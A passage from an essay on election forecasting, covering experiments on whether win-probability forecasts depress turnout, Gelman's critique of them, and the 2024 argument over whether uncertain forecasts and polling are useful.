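Crane and Martin mention that lopsided forecasts may have led some Clinton supporters not to vote. They argue that naming a winner only when the evidence is clear helps to avoid forecasts that change the result.

Westwood and colleagues used a game to test whether forecasts affect voting. They gave 1,171 people $15 each and assigned them to teams at random in each of five rounds. A player gained $2 if her team won and lost $2 if it lost, and she could pay $1 to vote for it. Before deciding, she saw a randomly chosen vote share and a randomly chosen chance of winning. Compared with even odds, a 70–30 forecast reduced voting by 3.4 percentage points, and a 90–10 forecast reduced it by 6.9 points.

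The vote share had no detectable effect, but it varied only between 40% and 60%, so an effect would have been harder to detect. Per percentage point, the estimated effects of the vote share and the probability were similar. Probabilities may discourage voters more than vote shares do mainly because they move much further from 50%.

Paying a dollar to help an anonymous team also differs from voting for a president, which many people consider a duty. In the first experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote, whichever kind of forecast they saw. The researchers reply that saying so costs nothing, which is why they charged for voting in the game. They acknowledge that experiments in real elections would be more convincing.

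Gelman accepts that probabilities lead people to overestimate the margin, but he doesn't know whether this affects elections. He is sceptical of claims that small interventions have large effects on behaviour, because he has seen too many such claims and because many other things influence whether people vote. He is equally unimpressed by a separate study that found no significant effect on people's intention to vote, because it had too few participants to rule out an effect.

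He adds that a small effect could matter in a close election, and imagines that 5% of the people who follow forecasts stay at home and that two thirds of those who stay at home are Democrats. If a third of all voters followed forecasts, 1.7% of voters would stay at home, and the Democrat's margin would fall by about 0.6 points because the Democrats would lose twice as many votes as the Republicans. Clinton lost Michigan by 0.2 points, Pennsylvania by 0.7 and Wisconsin by 0.8, and needed all three to win. On these assumptions, the effect could explain her defeat in Wisconsin only if nearly half of the state's voters followed forecasts.

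Abstaining would have removed only part of the danger, because at a 5% error level The Huffington Post and Princeton would still have named Clinton, and their forecasts were the most likely to persuade her supporters that she had already won. Westwood and colleagues didn't show participants an abstention, so their experiments don't show whether people would understand one better than a probability.

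### The forecasters who "gave up"

The argument over the 2024 election suggests that people misread uncertain forecasts too. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Leif Weatherby, director of a digital theory lab at New York University, wrote that "2024 was the year the election forecasters gave up." They cited Silver's even odds and polling averages that had Trump and Harris within a point of each other in six swing states. "Whatever happened, it was supposed to be razor thin," they wrote, yet Trump won every swing state.

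Gelman replied in 2025 that an uncertain forecast is still a forecast, and that an uncertain result need not be close. About two weeks before the vote, Silver had written that an ordinary polling error of about three points could give either candidate all seven swing states. Morris, who by then ran FiveThirtyEight, had calculated that a four-point error in one direction would give Trump 312 electoral votes, while the same error in the other direction would give Harris 319. Split Ticket (2024), another forecasting site, gave Harris a 53% chance and Trump 47%, and its most likely single outcome was that one of them would win all seven states.

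These forecasts are consistent because polls tend to miss in the same direction everywhere. If seven states were each even and their results were independent, the chance of one candidate winning all seven would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6%. If the same polling error decided every state, one candidate would always win all seven, and the forecast would still be 50–50. Gelman adds that the election was close, since Trump's margin in the popular vote was under two points.

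Recht and Weatherby also argue that polling is useless because response rates are in the single digits, so pollsters have to correct their samples using guesses about the electorate. Recht added that anyone who can't sample randomly shouldn't survey. Gelman answers that almost no survey of people uses a random sample, and that an error of about three points is tolerable for most purposes, though not for naming the winner of a near-tie. His reply is persuasive because even a poll too imprecise to separate two candidates in a close race can rule out a landslide.

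Withholding a call would have been at least as open to the charge of giving up, and would have given readers less information. ABC News (2025) published a review by an analyst who had not predicted a winner in 2024 because the polls showed a toss-up. That decision was reasonable, but readers could not have learned from it that a sweep of the swing states was likely. A forecaster who withholds a call could avoid this problem by also publishing the range of results she expects.

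Crane himself published odds in 2024 that made Trump about a 2-to-1 favourite, a chance of roughly 67%, based on polls, early voting and other data. At a 5% error level, the rule in his paper with Martin would have kept both candidates on the list. His odds are hard to reconcile with the paper's view that only small probabilities are worth acting on, because a bettor who trusted them had reason to pay up to 67 cents for a ticket worth $1 if Trump won. Trump's victory is only slight evidence that Crane's forecast was better than an even one, since his forecast gave that result a probability only a third higher. Crane expected people to read his odds as a call, and wrote before the vote that they would inevitably call him an idiot if Harris won.
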